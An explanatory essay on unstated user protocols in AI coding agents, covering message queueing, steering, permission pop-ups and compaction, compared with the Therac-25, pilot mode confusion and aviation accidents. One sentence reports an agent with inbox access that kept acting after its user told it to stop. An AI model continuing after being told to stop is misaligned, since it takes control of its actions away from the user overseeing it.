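# Unstated user protocols as hidden safety assumptions in deployed AI agents

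## What is an unstated user protocol?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. Many agents are safe only if their users behave in a certain way, and often nobody has told the users this. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a small example in a forum post about a version from August 2025, *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*. The user was typing a message while the agent worked. Just before the user pressed Enter to send it, a pop-up opened asking to check out files, an operation that can replace the files on disk with stored versions. The keystroke went to the pop-up and approved the request, and the user lost their files.

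Cursor's agent asked before it acted, but this safeguard works only if the user sends a request, doesn't type until a prompt appears, reads the prompt and then answers it.

A *user protocol* is the order, timing, wording or attention that a system needs from its user to work as designed. It is *unstated* if nobody tells the user about it at the point of use, even if the designer knows about it or it appears in a manual. Cursor's protocol was, roughly, "do not type while the agent is working".

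### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The user sends a message. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, combines that message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text it sent before, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call. The harness then shows the reply to the user and the work stops.

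Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. After the first model call, the harness runs the tests, and three fail. After the second, it reads two files. After the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth call produces the reply telling the user that the tests pass. The user sent one message and got one reply, with four model calls and five tool calls in between. According to Bolin, there can be hundreds of calls.

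The terminology is inconsistent. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the reply, while Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop. It is clearer to use *turn* as in conversation, for one party's contribution, after which the other should respond. The whole chain of calls that follows one message is then a *run*, as it is in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

The harness sends the conversation again with every call, so the input keeps growing. Every model has a *context window*, the maximum amount of text that one call can take in and put out. As the conversation nears that limit, the harness performs *compaction*, which replaces the conversation with a summary that fits. Codex users once had to type a command for this, but now it happens automatically. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a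 conversation may not survive compaction, and advises users to put lasting rules in a particular file, which the harness sends with each request. Putting rules in that file is therefore another user protocol, and a user who instead types "never touch the live database" at the start of a long session may lose that rule without having done anything wrong.

### Where a second message can arrive

The model receives only what the harness includes in its input at the start of each call, so a message the user types during a run cannot reach it until a later call. The harness can hold the message until the run ends (queueing), insert it before the next model call (steering), or abort the run.

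Products differ on this, sometimes within one company. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* documents a kit for building software on its Copilot agent. The kit queues messages by default, but developers can choose steering, which GitHub describes as "best-effort". If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the steering message takes effect after that call completes. Copilot's command-line version treats anything the user sends during a run as steering and has no separate queue, so users can't rely on the same habits in both.

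The most detailed rules are in OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. OpenClaw is an agent that people can reach through chat services such as Telegram and Discord, and it steers by default. Suppose the model has requested three tool calls that run one after another, and the user writes "wait, not that folder" during the first. The first call finishes, the harness skips the other two, and the model receives the message. If the harness launched the three calls together, all three finish, even if the user sends the same message at the same moment.

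### A safety claim with a condition

Computer scientists have a compact way to write down what such a system promises. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, start from the usual form of the claim, which, with M for the machine, reads:

$$M \parallel E \models P$$

E is the environment, meaning everything that the world outside the machine, including its user, may do. P is the property that must always hold. The parallel bars mean that M and E run together, and the last symbol means that the combination satisfies P. The whole formula means that the machine M never does the dangerous thing when its users behave as E describes.

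Their example is a radiation therapy machine. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the words "beam ready" and then presses "b" to fire. That routine is E. P requires a component called the flattener to be in position whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. A program checks every sequence of steps that the machine and this nurse can produce together, and finds none that breaks P. Yet the real machine, the Therac-25, gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal.

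A nurse who does not wait for "beam ready" is not in E, so the program never checks what the machine does for that nurse. The machine might do something harmless or lethal, and the proof would be correct either way. A *deviation* is behaviour outside the pattern that the designer assumed. Adding a deviation to E creates a new environment, E′, and someone has to prove the claim again for E′, although it is possible to calculate which deviations a given machine tolerates.

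Removing behaviour from E does no damage, as Meira-Góes and colleagues point out, because every remaining sequence has already been checked. But with agents, a user who does less than the designer allowed for is not always safe, because not responding can be an input. Suppose a harness goes ahead if nobody answers its question within a minute. If E contains only users who answer in time, a user who goes to make coffee and misses the deadline deviates from E.

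Claims about coding agents are almost always informal, such as "it asks before it deletes anything". Like theorems about a system, they depend on *environment assumptions*, which are conditions on the world outside the system. A user protocol is the set of those conditions that concern the user.

### Order, timing, wording and attention

Assumptions about order require the user to wait their turn. *UI Bug*, a report on Google's code editor Antigravity, describes how an approval request from the agent erases whatever the user is typing. Losing a message matters less than losing a file, but Antigravity depends on the same assumption as Cursor, that nobody types while the agent works.

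A correction comes too late if the tool call it was meant to prevent has already started, so steering protects only users who read and react quickly. An answer can also come too early, as in the Cursor case. A change to another coding agent's code, *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, addresses this by discarding keystrokes after a permission dialog appears until the user pauses. Each new keystroke restarts the wait, up to a fixed limit, after which the dialog accepts keys regardless. This removes most of the assumption about timing, but someone who keeps typing past the limit can still answer the dialog by accident.

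A user's wording matters when the system responds to one phrase but not to another that means the same to a person. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that its coding agent would start delivering messages during a run rather than after it, and suggested that users who found the change too abrupt write "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...". In OpenClaw, a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped, whereas the "/stop" command takes a separate path and reports what happened. The difference matters to anyone who gives such an agent access to an inbox, as one user did whose agent carried on after being told to stop.

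Some protocols assume that the user is paying attention and will read what is on the screen. Anthropic notes that Claude Code displays a correction as queued until the running tool calls finish. A user who misses the label may think the agent is already following the correction. OpenClaw's control panel shows "Steering…" on a message that is waiting for a tool that cannot safely stop, and the explanation appears only when the user hovers over it.

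One accident can involve several of these. The Cursor user typed out of turn, hit a key too soon after the pop-up opened and had no time to read it. The forum post proposed that Enter should never approve an agent's request, which would have made all three harmless.

### Three degrees of "unstated"

Sometimes the designer is unaware of the assumption. Antigravity's vanishing text looks like an example, since it is hard to believe that anyone at Google chose it, though an outsider can rarely be sure.

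A designer may also know about the assumption but not have written it down. The Cursor user said the Enter key fault was an old one that had gone away for a while and come back. If that is right, somebody at Cursor had already learned that people type ahead. That knowledge probably stayed with a few people and in an old patch, so it didn't keep the same assumption out of a later version.

The last possibility is that the rule is written down where the user will not see it. OpenClaw's sentence about requests to stop is deep in a long technical page on message queues. GitHub's warning that steering is "best-effort" is addressed to developers, and the people who use their products have no reason to read it. GitHub does advise developers to display the number of waiting messages, but the developers decide whether to do so. Written rules also go out of date. Amp reassured readers of its announcement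 that most of them would not need to change their habits, but a user who missed it and typed "Now, write the release notes", expecting the message to wait, would have redirected the agent mid-task.

### Why waiting seems too obvious to mention

People take turns in conversation without anybody telling them how. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings of natural talk to describe how they do it in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). Overwhelmingly, one person speaks at a time, although nobody has fixed in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long. Two people often talk at once, but only briefly. Most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap.

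In their account, speakers build turns out of units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or sometimes single words. Listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end from how it begins, and another person may take the turn at that point. If the speaker has chosen someone, say by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next. Otherwise, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If no one does, the speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

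These rules also produce the overlaps. Because the first person to start gets the turn, two people who want to speak both begin as early as they can and talk over each other. Overlaps also happen when a listener answers a question at its expected end while the speaker is still adding "please, sir". Most overlaps end quickly because they occur where the speaker was about to finish. When an overlap continues, one speaker breaks off mid-sentence. Sacks and colleagues remark that this repair itself breaks the rules, because a speaker is normally entitled to reach the end of the unit. People also apologise or repeat the words the overlap drowned out.

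Nobody therefore needs to announce the rules, and a mistake wastes only a second or two. Designers bring the same habits to an agent when they try it out. They type a request, wait, read the answer and type again. Displaying "please wait until the agent has finished" would seem as odd to them as printing it on a telephone. This is an inference, since the 1974 paper covers only conversation between people, but it would explain why competent designers leave the convention unstated.

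An agent's run offers few of the cues that make the convention work. The user can't tell from its first seconds whether it will take one tool call or several hundred. In Codex, the run ends when a reply appears and the cursor moves to the input box, which signals the user's turn. Until then, a silence can look like a gap that the user is free to fill. Repair is also harder, because a person who hears "no, wait" can stop mid-word, while a harness of the kind described above usually lets the running tool call finish first. A speaker can always say a sentence again, but Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they can undo only the agent's file edits, not what it has done to a remote database.

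## How did fast typing defeat the Therac-25's safety checks?

The Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine in the example above, is the classic case of an accident that depended on typing speed. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Two of the accidents happened in 1986 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, each after an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds.

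### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In both modes, it accelerated electrons into a narrow beam, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the electrons hit a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattener evened the X-rays out.

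The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode. If the machine produces that current while the turntable is in the electron position, no target or flattener is in the way, and the patient gets an enormous dose.

Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical *interlocks*, which prevent the beam from turning on until the equipment is in the right place. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

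### The accidents at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came in for his ninth treatment after surgeons had removed a tumour from his back. The operator typed his prescription at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. Most treatments used X-rays, and out of habit she typed "x" when she meant "e", for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up and changed the letter. The other values were correct, so she pressed Return several times to keep them. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

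The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. She pressed "P", for "proceed", which was the normal response to a pause. The patient had just felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator knew nothing of this until he pounded on the door. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later.

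On 11 April the same operator made the same mistake with another patient, corrected it in the same way and saw the same message. The man, who was being treated for skin cancer on his face, died three weeks later.

The operator waited for "beam ready" both times, as the routine in the formal example above requires. Editing the mode at the terminal was a normal way to use the machine, and nobody had told her to do it slowly.

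### What happened during the eight seconds

The Therac-25's computer ran several programs at once, which communicated through shared memory. One program read the keyboard and stored the mode the operator entered as a two-byte code. A second program, the setup routine, read one byte and loaded the beam settings. A third read the other byte and moved the turntable. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software never checked that the beam and the turntable agreed.

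After loading the beam settings, the setup routine adjusted the bending magnets, which were separate from the magnets on the turntable. It adjusted them one at a time with a pause after each, which took about eight seconds in total. In case the operator changed the mode during that time, the programmer had the software check for edits during the pauses and restart the setup if it found one. But the software checked only while a flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of the first pause instead of after the last magnet, so for most of the eight seconds it did not check for edits.

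Another flag recorded that data entry was complete. The keyboard program turned it on when the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the flag stayed on even if the cursor moved away again.

Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two concurrent activities finishes first. The table compares two operators who press the same keys at different speeds. The eight-second figure comes from Leveson and Turner, and the other times are illustrative.

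| Time | Fast operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Enters "x". The software loads the X-ray settings and starts on the magnets. | The same. |
| 1 s | The first pause ends, and the software stops looking for edits. | The same. |
| 3 s | Reaches the command line. The software marks data entry as complete. | Is still going through the other fields. |
| 5 s | Has moved back up and typed "e". The turntable goes to the electron position. | Reaches the command line. The software marks data entry as complete. |
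| 7 s | Is back on the command line. | Has moved back up and typed "e", and is still editing. |
| 8 s | The magnets are ready. The software finds no edit in progress and moves on, keeping the X-ray settings. | The magnets are ready. The software finds an edit in progress and starts again with the electron settings. |
| Later | "Beam ready" appears, with an X-ray current and the turntable set for electrons. | "Beam ready" appears, with everything set for electrons. |

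The fast column follows Leveson and Turner's explanation of the Tyler accidents, and the slow column is an inference from it. Leveson and Turner relied on AECL's description of the software, which they warn leaves some questions unanswered.

Slow typing could also be unsafe. If an operator had moved the cursor up but not yet changed the letter when the magnets were ready, the software could move on and miss the change, because the flag for complete data entry was already on. AECL later corrected both faults. It made the software turn off the first flag only after the last magnet was set, and it added a variable to record whether the cursor had left the command line.

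The machine's user protocol thus included an unwritten rule that an operator who had entered a mode must not change it and return to the command line within about eight seconds. An operator could not have discovered the rule from the screen, which showed "e" whether or not the setup routine had registered the change. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013), which later modelled the machine formally, makes the same point about what the operator could know.

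### Practice and testing

AECL had made fast typing easier. When it first built the system, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL changed the software to let them press Return to copy a value already set in the treatment room. An operator could then complete the form with a quick series of Returns. *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), an appendix to *Safeware*, calls it unrealistic to assume that operators would check each value carefully before pressing the key. The shortcut therefore relied on operators' attention, and it sped up their typing even though the setup routine relied on them not being too quick.

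The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. The operator had become faster with experience and still typed "x" from habit, and both made the fatal sequence more likely. A beginner who stopped to check each field would probably have taken more than eight seconds to complete the sequence.

Testers were unlikely to come across it either. To trigger it, they had to enter the wrong mode, reach the bottom of the screen, then go back, correct the mode and return in time. AECL tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine and only a little on a simulator. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but said when questioned that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whom Leveson and Turner quote, concluded that testing was unlikely to find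 every error that depends on an operator's precise timing.

Leveson points out that the software was highly reliable and had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this record as evidence of safety, but in most of those treatments the operator did not rapidly correct the mode, so the record revealed little about what would happen when one did.

After the first accident, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine in Tyler but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the man had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault that could have caused a shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

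### How the physicist and the operator reproduced the fault

After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. *Fatal Dose*, a magazine account of the accidents (Rose, 1994), describes the two of them staying at the console on a Friday after everyone else had gone home. They changed "x" to "e" over and over for hours until the message appeared. The fault depended on the speed of the edit, and Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

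Hager wrote down the procedure in *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*. The user enters "X", and the machine automatically selects an energy of 25 million electron volts. The user goes quickly to the bottom of the screen, immediately moves back up, and changes "X" to "E" and the energy from 25 to 10. The user then returns to the bottom, waits for "beam ready" and turns the beam on. According to the instructions, the machine delivers about 25,000 rads at the original energy of 25, not the 10 shown on the screen.

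An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the fault the next day and failed. Hager explained that he had to type quickly, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine. AECL had the machine, the software and its own engineers, but it needed the operator's memory of her ordinary working routine to learn that typing speed mattered.

### What the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden

The Therac-25 reused some software from an earlier AECL machine, the Therac-20, which contained the same fault. The fault had never injured anyone on the Therac-20 because that machine had independent protective circuits that prevented the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong.

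After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the fault on the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Fuses had been blowing and breakers tripping on that machine since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then not at all for months. Borger tried the odd ways students edited the settings and found that certain sequences triggered the same software fault and blew the fuses.

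In Chicago, beginners triggered the fault. Experience made the operator at Tyler fast, but people who didn't know the normal routine could also edit in unusual ways that the programmers hadn't allowed for.

The Therac-20's hardware protected patients but also made the software look better than it was. Nobody had traced the blown fuses to a software error, so the machine's lack of injuries gave no warning of what the same code could do without the protective circuits. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that designers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants still often replaced standard hardware interlocks with software.

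### Why the operator pressed "P"

The Therac-25 could stop a treatment in two ways. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the machine. After a "pause", she only had to press "P" to resume, which she could do up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Malfunction 54 caused a pause.

Pauses were common. A therapist at another clinic reported that low dose rates caused an average of 40 malfunctions on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her instructors had spoken of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

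A sheet on the side of the Tyler machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The operator had reason to think the dose was too low, because the screen showed 6 units. The beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so they gave a low reading. She would have had to treat this pause as an emergency even though the machine classed it as minor and displayed an underdose.

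An operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had also pressed "P" repeatedly while the display showed no dose, during a treatment in July 1985 that overdosed the patient. That November, Canadian regulators told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option to press "P". AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. Full compliance would not have prevented the first burst of radiation at Tyler, but it might have prevented the second burst that hit the first patient there.

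### The cursor-key letter

On 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to every Therac-25 user about a change in operating procedures. Until further notice, the cursor-up key "must not be used for editing or any other purpose". AECL told users to remove the key cap and fix the switch open with electrical tape or other insulation. Anyone who made a mistake would have to reset the prescription and enter all of it again.

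This turned the unstated rule into an instruction, and the tape made it harder to break. But the letter didn't mention the overdoses or explain what the key could do. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and told AECL to notify users again. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, gave no reason for disabling the key and lacked urgency. It also thought the letter implied that the inconvenience mattered more than disabling the key. A clinic that knew only about the inconvenience might well have peeled off the tape on a busy day.

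AECL promptly sent a new notice, but other keys had hidden conditions too. In January 1987 it issued a bulletin about editing the prescription after typing "B" but before pressing Return. The machine apparently treated the down and right arrows as Return at that point and started the beam. Only backspace and the left arrow were safe. The Cursor pop-up posed a similar hazard, since a key pressed for one purpose gave approval for another.

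In February 1987 the FDA concluded that the Therac-25 posed a significant risk of serious injury even at clinics that followed AECL's interim instructions. It asked AECL to tell clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment and required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

### Faults that had nothing to do with typing speed

A different software error had caused another overdose a month earlier, in Yakima, Washington. Before treatment, the operator had moved the turntable to a position where an ordinary light shines on the patient to help with aiming. The software was supposed to check that the turntable had left this position before allowing the beam to turn on, but it skipped the check if a counter was zero.

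The counter went up by one each time the setup test ran, several hundred times per setup. Its maximum was 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, which could also happen to someone working slowly and carefully, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the wrong place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

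The cause of the other three overdoses is less certain. Rose attributes the Hamilton accident and an earlier one at Yakima to the counter, but Leveson and Turner say no one can determine which software errors, if any, were responsible. They report the counter's link to Hamilton as speculation.

They also argue that no single coding error explains the accidents. One person wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. The company also failed to connect reports from different hospitals. In June 1985 a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, whose patient had been the first victim, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL told him it could not. Hager said that after the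 first Tyler accident, AECL staff told him they knew of no overdoses, although the company had investigated one in Hamilton eight months earlier.

Repairs were also slow. Nobody had installed the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, even nine months later. An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that these changes would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima.

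## What did studies of pilots find about mode confusion and automation surprise?

The operator at Tyler saw an "e" on her screen and reasonably believed that the Therac-25 was in electron mode. Researchers have closely studied this kind of mistake in airline pilots, who train on each type of aircraft they fly, take regular tests and use the controls every working day. If training and practice taught people everything they must do to use a machine safely, pilots would rarely make this mistake.

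A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input. Pressing "B" on the Therac-25 fired electrons in one mode and X-rays in the other. *Mode confusion* is a user's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected.

### What pilots reported

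Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 for NASA in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The plane's flight management system is a computer that can fly most of a route. Pilots can type in a whole flight path, with its altitudes and speeds. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading, into a panel and press a button for the mode that should reach it. Abbreviations on a display show which modes are active. Pilots can change altitude in at least five ways.

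Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the 737-300 for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had experienced problems with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so the figures may be too high for pilots in general. But when Earl Wiener put similar statements to Boeing 757 pilots a few years earlier, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were features they did not understand.

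In one example the pilots gave, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did, but left the cruise altitude in the computer at 31,000. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The user protocol was to tell the computer the new cruise altitude even though the aircraft was already flying at it, which a human colleague would not have needed to be told.

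Another 54 reports concerned entries the computer had rejected. Pilots used three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format, and they were often short of time.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it, one at a time. Fourteen averaged 1,011 hours in highly automated aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions during quiet periods.

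Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse in unusual situations. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, drives the engines to take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise. These were spoken answers, so they don't show how many pilots would have failed in a real emergency, where someone who felt the levers move might have held them back.

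Near the end of the flight, the aircraft was following radio beams down to the runway in approach mode. The researchers asked the pilots how they would leave that mode if a controller suddenly ordered them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked, which could have delayed an urgent turn.

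The researchers also switched off the beam that guides the aircraft's descent. The main sign was that a pointer and some guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing something from a screen is a poor way to signal a problem.

A simpler mistake was entering a new target without activating a mode to pursue it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to another crew member, who would understand from the new target alone that the pilot wanted to reach it. The pilots had applied a habit from human conversation to a machine, as people may do when they assume that an agent will stop to listen.

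Experience helped pilots but did not remove the deeper gaps in their understanding. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could do their jobs with a few familiar methods and rarely met situations that would have exposed their misunderstandings. This limits what designers can learn by asking users whether they understand a system.

In a later study, *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested whether pilots could explain such surprises. They analysed answers from 178 airline pilots to five scenarios in which the automation was working properly. In one, the aircraft is climbing and has just begun to level off at its target altitude when a controller assigns a lower one. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing because it has already switched to a mode that ignores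 the input. Only 49% of the pilots who received this scenario gave explanations that were all acceptable.

The figure was 83% for a scenario in which the aircraft turns too late to join a radio beam, a problem pilots also meet when flying by hand. It was 21% for a programmed descent that misses its altitude limits, where the crew cannot see the computer's calculations. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well.

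### Indirect mode changes

In the survey, 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a pilot sets a rate of climb that is too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the system switches to another mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply without anyone touching the controls. This is an *indirect mode change*, one that the user did not directly command. It can result from something the user did for another purpose, a sensor reading, or reaching a target set much earlier.

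Sarter and Woods discuss a fatal example, an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", which reduced the engines to idle, ignored programmed altitude limits and maintained speed by descending steeply. A pilot could enter it deliberately by pulling a knob, but selecting a lower altitude also activated it if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods believe that the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising the aircraft was within that range, and so had no reason to check for a change of mode. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain enough power. The 200-foot condition was as easy to miss as the eight-second window on the Therac-25.

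Wiener summed up pilots' difficulties with automation in three questions: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) added others from their conversations with pilots, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Showing the current mode does not answer all of these questions, because a pilot who can see the mode may still not know what the system will do next.

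Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, after the aircraft had flown through a target altitude or failed to descend. By then they might have little time to correct it.

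### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the aircraft as too high when it was five nautical miles from the runway.

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change". The altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand in this mode put the autothrottle into a state called "hold", in which it stays connected but does not control airspeed. The pilot had meant only to reduce power, and neither he, the instructor beside him, nor the third pilot observing them noticed the change.

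At 500 feet, the airspeed had fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for landing, which may have made the approach look better than it was. But the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. The speed kept falling, and at about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb in time.

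The pilot expected the autothrottle to prevent this. Informa Markets reported that an instructor had shown him in a simulator how a disconnected autothrottle would "wake up" and add power if the speed fell too low, and that he was "astonished" by it. The demonstration was accurate and gave him good reason to trust the protection, but it did not cover an autothrottle that was connected and in hold, which would not add power in that situation. According to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, the crew had 24 seconds after falling below the target speed to recognise that the autothrottle would not respond.

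Other experts had misunderstood it too. FlightGlobal quoted Robert Sumwalt of the NTSB as saying that an instructor had called the behaviour an "anomaly" when Boeing had designed the aircraft to work that way. A test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had not understood the similar system on the Boeing 787. The head of training at a large operator of 777s doubted that crews widely knew about the behaviour.

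The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. The others were fatigue, poor communication between the pilots, inadequate training in visual approaches and inadequate supervision by the instructor.

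The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reports that Asiana's procedures required pilots to announce the modes they selected. The pilot probably didn't announce "flight level change", and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps, so he missed the change. Asiana encouraged pilots to use automation fully and gave them little practice in flying by hand. The aircraft had a low-speed warning, but Boeing had designed it for cruising at altitude, where a crew has more time to recover than just above a runway.

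The order in which the crew used two switches also mattered. Each pilot had a switch for a "flight director", which displays steering guidance. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at once on flight 214, the autothrottle would have left hold mode and maintained 137 knots. The crew followed the practice loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

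Asiana accepted that the crew's failure to monitor the speed and abandon the landing was the likely cause. But the airline argued, as KQED reported, that the autothrottle should have maintained the speed even in hold, and US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Both accounts can be right, because watching the airspeed would have saved the aircraft, but trusting the autothrottle gave the pilots less reason to watch it.

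### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

The design on Asiana 214 relied on pilots knowing about an exception, while the Boeing 737 MAX design relied on how fast they would react. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle better when its nose was high. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. This is a form of *trim*, an adjustment that holds the nose up or down without steady pressure on the controls. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high,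 MCAS started again five seconds later.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes how Boeing estimated the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim. On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

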